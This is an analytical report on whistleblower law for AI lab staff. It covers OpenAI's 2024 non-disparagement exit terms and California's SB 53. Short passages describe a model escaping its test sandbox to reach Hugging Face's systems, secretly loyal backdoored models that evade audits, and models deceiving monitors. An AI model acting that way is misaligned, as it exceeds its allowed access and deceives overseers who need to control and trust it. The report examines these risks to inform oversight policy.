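# Whistleblower protections for AI lab employees as a check on secret insider schemes

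## What is an insider scheme, and why would an employee's report matter?

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who makes such a report. California passed such a law for the staff of frontier AI companies in 2025 (SB 53), and a federal bill is pending in Congress. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the few firms that build the most capable AI models. They use those models before the public can, so employees may be the only people able to notice if a colleague or an executive misuses one.

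An insider scheme is the secret use of a company's AI capabilities by a few people inside it, for purposes they hide from others who would otherwise have a say, such as colleagues, the board, investors or the government. Confidentiality alone does not make a scheme, since companies keep unreleased models to themselves for ordinary commercial reasons and sometimes for safety. The term also excludes cases where a model misbehaves with no person behind it.

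Unreleased models make an insider scheme possible because they can give a few people a capability that outsiders cannot see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), a primer, pointed to evidence that companies already used their own models internally, sometimes long before release. It argued that they might have strong reasons to keep their best future systems in-house permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. A Chinese summary of the Axios report, 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), adds that both companies have models far stronger than their public ones, and that people in and around the companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether.

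Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* roughly estimates the gap using a chart by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models scored on average about 5 points above its public ones on the chart's capability index. But the chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it measures the company's lead over the public. An insider scheme also needs either a lead over colleagues, which the chart cannot show, or a way to use a widely shared model for a purpose that colleagues don't know about.

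When a public product misbehaves, users notice and the company often fixes it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use removes this check entirely, even though companies use internal models to build the ones they later release. Two proposals would narrow the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public has. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days, and Brinton would allow only publicly released models in internal research. Without such a rule, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose, the audits it permits, and its staff.

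*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, is the most developed account of what insiders might do with an exclusive lead. It argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and that any of them can refuse. AI that could do their work would make their cooperation unnecessary. The paper describes three ways this raises the risk of a coup. Leaders of a government or army could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them. The heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its models, which might then pass them on to the successors they help to train. A few senior people could also gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking,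 and build up their power until a coup became feasible.

The remedies they propose include rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, sharing the strongest systems among several parties, and closer government oversight of AI projects. Whistleblower protection belongs with the last of these. But their argument also implies that if AI does the work that once took a hundred accomplices, a hundred fewer people could report the scheme. Whistleblowing is therefore most valuable while a scheme still needs people to carry it out, or at least while people still see the work being done. The paper concerns systems more capable than today's and offers no case of a coup by these means, but it is useful here because it shows how access and secrecy combine.

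### Five test schemes

Most insider schemes would fall well short of a coup. Five hypothetical ones cover enough ground to test a law against:

1. A hidden loyalty: a few people train a model so that it covertly serves them, or a sponsor, while it behaves normally for everyone else.
2. A directed break-in: insiders set an unreleased model to break into the computer systems of a rival, a public body or some other outsider.
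3. Private trading: executives invest their own money on the strength of what an unreleased model has found, before anyone outside knows of the finding.
4. Covert political influence: insiders use an unreleased model to sway voters or officials, and conceal who is behind the effort.
5. A concealed model: the people running a project hide a model's existence, or how capable it is, from the board, investors and the government.

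*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents the first test models deliberately built with a limited form of hidden loyalty, to find out whether auditors can detect it. An ordinary backdoor has a fixed trigger and a fixed result. A model with a full secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or organisation in whatever circumstances arise, without anyone having to choose the harmful act in advance. The test models fall between the two. According to the paper's title, they still evade black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question a model and read its answers. If real secret loyalties also evade these audits, the people who handled the training data may know something that no outside tester can find.

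The break-in is also plausible. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one ordered the attack, so it was not an insider scheme, but it suggests that the ability exists and that a scheme would only have to add the intent.

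### What a report has to get through

For an employee's report to stop any of these, five conditions must be met. Someone must see the act or some trace of it, recognise it for what it is, and be willing to speak. They must also have someone they can lawfully tell, and whoever receives the report must act on it.

The chance that one employee's report gets all the way through is the product of the chances of success at each of the five steps, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. This product can never exceed the smallest of the five chances. For illustration, if four steps each have a 90% chance and one has a 10% chance, the product is about 7%. Making one of the 90% steps certain would still leave the total at about 7%, while raising the 10% step to 50% would increase it to about 33%.

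An employee can report a scheme only after seeing it and recognizing it, and which step is harder varies from scheme to scheme. Seeing it is harder when two or three people share access to a model and have it do the work. Recognizing it can be hard even in plain view, because a colleague who watches a model attack a computer system may reasonably assume it is a routine security test. Still, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observe that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, and that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the expertise to identify its risks. They also note that, when they wrote, the United States mostly lacked other ways for the government to learn of such problems, such as mandatory outside audits and safety tests before release.

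Laws against retaliation (firing, demotion, threats or other harm done to a worker because of a protected report) act mainly on the third step, willingness. A law that names who may receive a report also provides the fourth, a recipient. The usual standard of proof, reasonable belief, gives some indirect help with recognition, because a worker needs reasonable grounds but does not have to be right. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces many of these laws, generally treats a mistaken report as protected if the worker reasonably and in good faith believed that a violation had occurred or could occur. No anti-retaliation law can ensure that an employee witnesses the scheme. For the last step, *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), recommends a dedicated government office or hotline, partly so that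 reports reach a body equipped to respond.

### Where the law starts

By default, American employers can fire workers without a good reason. In California, for example, either party may end a job with no fixed term at will, on notice to the other (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). Whistleblower protections are exceptions to this rule. Each makes it unlawful to fire someone for a particular reason, and a worker not covered by any exception can still be fired under the general rule.

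LawAI explains that no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead legislated sector by sector and subject by subject. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists protections for nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government's own staff in 1989, airlines in 2000, and Wall Street in 2010. Such laws often followed disasters. The collapse of the energy company Enron, for example, led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud.

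The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) shows how specific these laws can be. A 1980 act protects school employees who tell the public about asbestos in school buildings. Another law protects employees and contractors who report antitrust crimes. The 2009 economic stimulus act protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one had broken a law, but only if the danger was related to stimulus money. OSHA enforces more than 20 such laws, in areas that include pipelines, railroads, food, securities and money laundering but not artificial intelligence.

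Tech workers have no dedicated whistleblower statute, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. They may be able to use the workplace-safety law or Sarbanes-Oxley where the facts fit. Whistleblower statutes forbid punishing a worker for a protected disclosure, but they differ on who can make one, what it must say and who must receive it. They also differ on procedure. A worker has 30 days to file a retaliation claim under the workplace-safety law, but 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department under the antitrust law. An AI researcher who discovered something worrying would have to work out which law applied, if any did, before choosing whom to tell.

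State law partly fills the gap. Most frontier companies have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI, writing before SB 53 passed, called it the most important existing protection for these employees. But it requires the employee to have at least reasonable cause to believe that a law was broken. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with safeguards its staff think are flimsy, and publicly misstates the test results. It is uncertain whether any of that is illegal, so under the law as they described it, it was also uncertain whether an employee who told the government would be protected. Most states' laws have the same limit. Sayidali and colleagues name New York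 as the exception, though LawAI also points to Illinois, where the statute covers good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger. Courts in many states also forbid firings that violate a clearly established "public policy", but an employee can seldom tell beforehand whether a judge will decide that firing someone for a particular report does so.

Much of what an employee would need to reveal about an unreleased model is likely to be a trade secret, and wrongfully disclosing one can lead to a lawsuit or even prosecution. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover someone who goes to a newspaper or who reports a danger that breaks no law.

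Contracts can also discourage employees from reporting. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal a company's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. American courts generally enforce agreements that adults sign. They sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce these promises against genuine whistleblowers, but a worker finds out only at the end of a case. Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the company would lose. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that anti-retaliation laws generally cover only retaliation at work, which leaves employers room to sue. Employees can in principle refuse to sign, but LawAI doubts that many seriously consider it while filling out hiring paperwork, or when they are leaving and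 the employer is threatening to withhold shares they have already earned.

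## How did OpenAI's exit agreements keep former staff silent?

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could keep the equity they had already earned only if they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal the agreement's terms. Kelsey Piper, a reporter for the news site Vox, broke the story on 17 May 2024 and published the underlying documents the following week. In a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Piper wrote that former employees who broke the ban on criticism could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

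The threat was powerful because OpenAI employees often receive most of their pay as equity, a share of ownership in the company. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. Under OpenAI's standard terms in 2023, nothing vested in the first year, a quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Someone who left after two years would have earned half of their grant. Employees expect to lose unvested equity when they quit, but they tend to think of vested equity as already theirs, like salary in the bank.

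### From vested equity to a promise of silence

OpenAI's staff held their equity as "units" in a holding company, under the terms of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims". If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including vested ones, and they would have to return any payments received on those units since leaving. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, so an employee who read this clause on joining had little reason to expect a ban on criticism. But the clause also let OpenAI insist on a release in a form it found acceptable, and the few limits on what the company could demand did not concern speech.

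The release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees demanded much more than a promise not to sue. Employers ordinarily offer extra money for signing a severance agreement, but OpenAI offered only to let people keep the equity units they had already vested. The agreement treated those units as payment for signing, and another paragraph let OpenAI recover any payment made under the agreement, including equity, if it proved a breach. The former employee would then also owe damages and OpenAI's legal fees. Their equity therefore remained at risk after they signed, for as long as the promises lasted.

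The promise not to disparage had no end date. It covered any "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to a third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Since "defamatory" already covers damaging falsehoods, "disparaging" and "derogatory" would cover true statements too. The promise also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and investors, so a former employee who publicly accused one executive of misusing a model could be in breach even while praising the company.

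Departing employees also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people talked. Outsiders therefore could not tell a satisfied former employee from a silenced one, and staff who were thinking of leaving could not learn from those who already had. In a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter said that people who had signed broad agreements tended to avoid the subject altogether because they were unsure what they could legally say.

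Most departing employees signed the release, and the time limits made it harder for them to get advice first. The equity terms gave them 60 days to sign a release, but the one OpenAI offered lapsed after seven, so anyone who took longer would have needed OpenAI to issue a new one. Vox obtained emails in which former employees asked for another week or two to find a lawyer. A company representative told one of them that OpenAI required the signature within seven days, and told another that not signing "could impact your equity".

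When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling that person's units and warned instead that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. A tender offer is an organised sale in which staff of a private company may sell some of their equity to approved buyers. Because the company has no stock market listing, this may be their only chance for years to turn equity into money. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, the company decided who could sell, how much and at what price. It could therefore make a critic's units worthless in practice without cancelling them, at least until the company went public.

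The same terms also let OpenAI buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time, whether or not they wanted to sell. It could also cancel the units of someone it had removed on certain grounds, including a good-faith judgement that the person's continued membership would be materially adverse to the company's interests. A company could easily take that view of a public critic. Former employees told Vox that they remained nervous because OpenAI could give up any one of its powers and still have others.

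The release still allowed former employees to give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations, but they had to give up any money they might receive as a result. They also waived existing legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, to the extent the law allowed. On paper, someone who had seen an insider scheme could still report it to the government, but could not warn the public in terms that damaged OpenAI.

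### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. The equity he stood to lose was reportedly worth nearly $2 million. In the simeon_c discussion, he said it was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

The documents left someone in this position with three choices:

| Choice | Vested equity | Other consequences |
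|---|---|---|
| Sign and stay silent | Keeps $2 million | Cannot criticise OpenAI |
| Sign, then criticise OpenAI | May lose $2 million | May also owe damages and OpenAI's legal fees |
| Refuse to sign | May lose $2 million | Free to criticise, but still bound by earlier confidentiality promises |

The cost of the second and third choices depends on how likely OpenAI was to carry out its threats. Suppose a departing employee put that chance at 20% in both cases. Refusing to sign would cost $400,000 on average. Signing and later criticising the company would cost the same $400,000 plus a fifth of any damages and fees, so anyone certain to speak would do better to refuse. Signing would cost nothing to someone who was certain to stay silent. These averages understate the problem, because few families would accept a one-in-five chance of losing most of what they own.

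Kokotajlo was in neither position. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI but was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was in effect offering to pay up to $2 million for an option he might never use. Most people would not do that, so OpenAI only had to ask for the promise when leavers had no definite plan to speak and a great deal to lose. It didn't need to make them afraid of any particular disclosure.

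Staff with more vested equity also had more to lose. They would usually have been senior or long-serving employees, who are also the most likely to know who has access to an unreleased model and what it is being used for.

The commenters proposed two ways to lower the financial cost of refusing to stay silent. simeon_c suggested that donors who fund AI safety work repay part of what Kokotajlo had lost, to reward his decision and encourage others to follow. Another commenter thought a lawsuit would be a better use of the money. A ruling that OpenAI could not take back vested equity would benefit every former employee. OpenAI backed down on vested equity within weeks, so neither idea had to be tested.

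### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded publicly on 18 May, the day after the first Vox article. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

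The documents that Vox then published made this account harder to accept. Altman signed the April 2023 holding-company agreement, which had a clause cancelling the units of anyone who did not sign a release. He may not have read the clause, since chief executives sign many long agreements that their lawyers have drafted. Kwon's position is more awkward because his name, as general counsel, is on the exit letter, which plainly states that leavers with vested units had to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Staff were also enforcing the policy by email that spring. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

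Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message OpenAI sent to former employees on 23 May, in which the company said it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed. Under those terms, Kokotajlo would keep his equity after all. OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Piper later wrote that the release had reached nearly everyone it should have. Some people who had signed before 2019 received no message, but those Piper knew of were released after writing to the company.

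Some current and former employees wanted commitments from the whole industry. On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient, since many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

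1. Make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism in which they may also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
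4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle would prohibit practices very close to those OpenAI had just abandoned, and its wording would also bar companies from excluding critics from tender offers. The fourth goes much further, because it would sometimes let employees reveal facts they had promised to keep confidential. The signatories accepted that people should first use an anonymous internal and regulatory process, but only once an adequate one existed.

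Time magazine counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind among the letter's thirteen signatories. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. OpenAI had by then promised not to touch vested equity, so its four current employees presumably had other worries, such as losing their jobs. The signatories wrote that some of them feared "various forms of retaliation", given past cases across the industry.

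On 22 July, U.S. Senator Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether the company would remove any other provisions it could use to penalise employees who publicly raised concerns, such as by excluding them from tender offers.

Kwon replied on 31 July. NDTV (2024) reported that OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, again except where they were mutual. On tender offers, Kwon repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, which did not answer the senators' question. A spokesperson had told Vox in May that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. This was reassuring, but it was not the commitment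 the senators had asked for.

On 1 August, after whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked the company for its revised contracts and for the number of times since 2023 that employees had sought its permission to give information to federal authorities. A week later, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) followed up on Kwon's reply to the senators, which said that OpenAI had introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024 and that its employee handbook now said staff could report to any government agency. They asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the handbook or the employment contract would prevail if the two conflicted. The last question is important because the handbook's permission is of little use to employees whose signed contracts forbid such reports.

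### What ended the practice, and what survived it

The timing suggests that press exposure ended the practice. OpenAI apologised one day after the first article and wrote to former staff five days after that. No court or regulator had ruled on the agreements when OpenAI dropped them. The SEC complaint and the first letter from senators came in July, and the other letters from Congress followed in August. Kwon said the team had found the problem a month earlier, so OpenAI might have fixed it anyway. But Vox reported that the news caused an uproar inside the company. OpenAI depends on keeping researchers who could easily work elsewhere, so the uproar seems a likelier reason why it acted so quickly.

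The law played a smaller part. The employee who hired a lawyer got OpenAI to change its threat but not withdraw it. Warren and Trahan say that OpenAI sent a second message and updated its documents in July, the month the SEC complaint became public and the first senators wrote. Outside pressure may have helped get OpenAI to put its promise into its documents, though it may already have been doing so.

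Press exposure can come late, and it depends on people being willing to speak. If Kwon's date is right, the provision lasted about five years before a reporter exposed it, and the agreement itself required secrecy. The story came out because some people refused to sign and others leaked hundreds of pages. If all departing employees had signed and kept quiet, the practice could have continued for much longer. OpenAI gave up the provision voluntarily, so it could bring it back in some other form unless a law or an enforceable contract stopped it.

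Former staff remained bound by their earlier confidentiality duties whether or not they signed the exit agreement. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, said in the simeon_c discussion that he was still not completely free to speak because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined. Refusing only spared him new ones. For those who signed, OpenAI stated in the release that their earlier confidentiality agreements remained in full force. It also described confidential information very broadly, listing trade secrets and computer programs but also staffing, policies, operational procedures, practices and even "philosophies". Leavers needed the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose any of these.

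Buck, a commenter in the same discussion who had signed several OpenAI NDAs, defended such agreements as reasonable and standard because they cover only what people learn through their relationship with the company. He thought non-disparagement agreements were a much bigger problem. Most companies could not operate without some duty of confidentiality, and an AI lab has stronger reasons for one than most, because stolen technical details could help a hostile government or a criminal. Other commenters replied that broad wording and legal uncertainty lead people to say almost nothing about a former employer.

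Since May 2024, former OpenAI employees have been able to say publicly that they no longer trust the company's leaders. But to expose an insider scheme that uses a concealed model, they would need to say that the model exists, what it can do and who has been using it, all of which is likely to be confidential. The end of non-disparagement therefore makes it easier for them to give vague warnings, but does much less to help them share the specific evidence that would let an outsider investigate. To share that evidence, an employee must still rely on the legal exceptions for reports to government, such as the trade-secret immunity, or risk breaking a contract.

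### Exit terms at other companies, and since 2024

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Unlike OpenAI, he said, Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, and it had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that it would not enforce old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. An employee who refuses a severance agreement loses an extra payment, which is usually a much smaller loss than most of a family's savings. But some of the earlier agreements were unclear about whether people could disclose that they had signed, so outsiders again could not tell who was bound.

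Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and immediately said on social media that the leading AI companies were overvalued. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho held about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, which he could not sell until the company had listed on the stock market and the subsequent lockup on insider sales had ended. Under the 2024 release, OpenAI could have argued that his post was disparaging and tried to recover the shares. Ho's willingness to speak freely, including to a national magazine, is consistent with the company having kept its promise. But it is weak evidence about whether former staff can raise safety concerns, because Ho gave an opinion on the whole industry's finances that any investor might hold and revealed no secrets. He also had vested equity after only eight months, so the rule that nothing vests in the first year no longer applied,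 at least for him.

Even after the gag ends, former employees with shares like Ho's can lose money by criticizing the company. Someone with $700,000 in unsold shares would lose $70,000 if they revealed something that cut the company's value by 10%, and a serious scandal could cost them far more. Speaking out is easier for employees who can sell their shares, and Ho advised former colleagues to sell if they were eligible for a tender offer.

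The researcher Coxon avoided this conflict at Anthropic by leaving in September 2026, after four months. Anthropic's stock begins to vest after six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he left with none. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His case differs from Kokotajlo's because Anthropic took nothing he had already earned. But he evidently expected people to find a warning more credible from someone with no stock in the company. Google researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years of work, according to the same report, so their stock had presumably vested.

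Much less is public about what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI ask of people who leave. Google and Meta are publicly traded, so employees can normally sell their vested shares on the open market, and neither company can threaten to exclude a critic from a tender offer. They could still offer severance pay in return for silence, as many employers do. If such an agreement also required the signer to keep its terms secret, as OpenAI's did, outsiders would probably learn of it only if someone refused to sign it or broke it.

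## What does California's SB 53 protect?

SB 53 protects people who work for frontier AI companies in California when they report certain dangers or breaches of the law to a government authority or inside the company. It took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, drew on the experts' June 2025 report for SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

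The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds to two codes. Its additions to the Business and Professions Code place new duties on AI companies, such as publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents. Its additions to the Labor Code, sections 1107 to 1107.2, give "covered employees" the right to report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. Other employees rely on section 1102.5, the older California law for employees who report a breach of law. Since the new duties are law, any employee can now report a company for failing to meet them.

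### Who is covered

The protections apply at any frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

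A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property loss.
2. A catastrophic risk, a term the law defines separately, comes true and causes harm.
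3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

This definition could cover a handful of people or a large share of the staff. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that everyone who works on information security helps to prevent the theft of model weights, so a court could decide that they are all covered. It could also limit coverage to the safety team, or to those members of the team who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who maintains the computers used for training might notice an unexplained training run and be unable to tell which reading a court would choose.

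Two details of the text favour the broader reading. The Labor Code's definition covers theft of model weights that causes only property loss, while the parallel definition in the Business and Professions Code, which determines what companies must report, requires death or bodily injury. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally.

The protections do not cover contractors or the outside firms that test models for the companies. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. The definition does not mention former employees, so it is unclear how far these sections help people who have already left.

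There are reasonable arguments for protecting only a small group, but they assume that employees can tell whether they are in it. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for handling these incidents are probably the best judges of them, so their reports should be better informed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, argued in the San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. He also said the companies had a legitimate concern about their trade secrets. But a cautious employee who can't tell whether they are covered may stay silent even though a court would have protected them.

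### What counts as a catastrophic danger

A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. To be catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

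- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

LawAI reads the second item as excluding any crime, however large, that a person directs the model to commit. On that reading, there is an awkward gap in a law that might otherwise expose insider schemes.

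The Legislature also excluded some risks. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that such activity can be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

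Finally, SB 53 does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. In the Labor Code sections, property damage appears only in the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the clause means that an incident isn't catastrophic just because it cuts a company's market value by $1 billion. The San Francisco Public Press instead took the clause to limit what a whistleblower could sue to recover. A company that took back an employee's shares to punish a protected report would presumably still be retaliating.

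A case might meet one part of the test but not another. If a model stole more than $1 billion without hurting anyone, the theft would meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but a court might not regard it as a danger to public health or safety.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger, even if it has not yet caused any harm. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe, but this confuses the dangers employees may report with the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Most critical safety incidents do require harm, but that definition determines who is a covered employee and what the company must report to the state.

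SB 53 uses the usual standard of reasonable belief, so a whistleblower does not have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had backed an early draft, assumed otherwise and complained that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball. She still has a point about how the threshold will look to someone deciding whether to speak, because nobody can calculate the likely death toll from a kind of failure that has never happened. LawAI worries that this difficulty will put people off.

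Taken literally, the test excludes a danger that would kill 49 people, or one that would kill hundreds across separate incidents. LawAI calls the death threshold unprecedented, and Luskin notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that protects Wall Street whistleblowers, sets no minimum amount of damage.

The main argument for a high threshold comes from the experts Newsom convened, who advised lawmakers to focus on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technologies, such as search engines. Business groups added that other laws already deal with ordinary hazards, and cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects workers who report unsafe working conditions. But that section concerns hazards at work. If a model endangered 30 members of the public and the company had broken no law, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported it.

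### What every employee can report

SB 53 created several duties, and any employee can report a breach of them under section 1102.5:

- Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must then follow it.
- All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.
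- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.
- All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
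- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

LawAI considers this expansion of what employees can report SB 53's major success. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, it was unclear whether the company's misstatements about its cyberattack tests broke any law. Under SB 53, they would be illegal if they concerned catastrophic attacks that the model could carry out by itself, and any employee could report them. If the model could only help a human attacker, the risk would fall outside the definition, and it would again be unclear whether the misstatements were illegal.

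The duty to follow the framework may be more useful, because it turns a company's own promises into legal obligations. A framework must describe how the company manages risks from internal use and how it secures unreleased weights against both insiders and outsiders. If a framework allowed only certain teams to use an unreleased model, an employee who saw an executive ignore this rule could report a breach of law without having to show that anyone was in danger.

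Companies write their own frameworks, which weakens the protection. A vague framework gives employees little to report. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

The duty to report incidents is less helpful to someone who wants to give an early warning. Of the four kinds of incident, all but deception by a model require harm, so a company that doesn't report a near miss usually hasn't broken a reporting rule.

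### Who may receive a report

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Any employee who reports a breach of law under section 1102.5 has more options, because that section covers reports to any government or law enforcement agency.

SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI and Luskin both think the term may not include members of Congress. Luskin also asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It must mean California's, because the bill requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature every year. The U.S. Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

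SB 53 oddly omits the Office of Emergency Services from the recipients it lists for protected reports, even though companies must send the office their incident reports and members of the public may do so too. A covered employee who told the office about a danger that broke no law would not have the protection SB 53 gives for telling a listed recipient.

Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The office must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during its initial review, and it refers calls to the appropriate authority (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). LawAI and Luskin find the confidentiality rules too weak. The public cannot obtain a covered employee's report through a records request, but the Attorney General may share it with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government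 or other state agencies.

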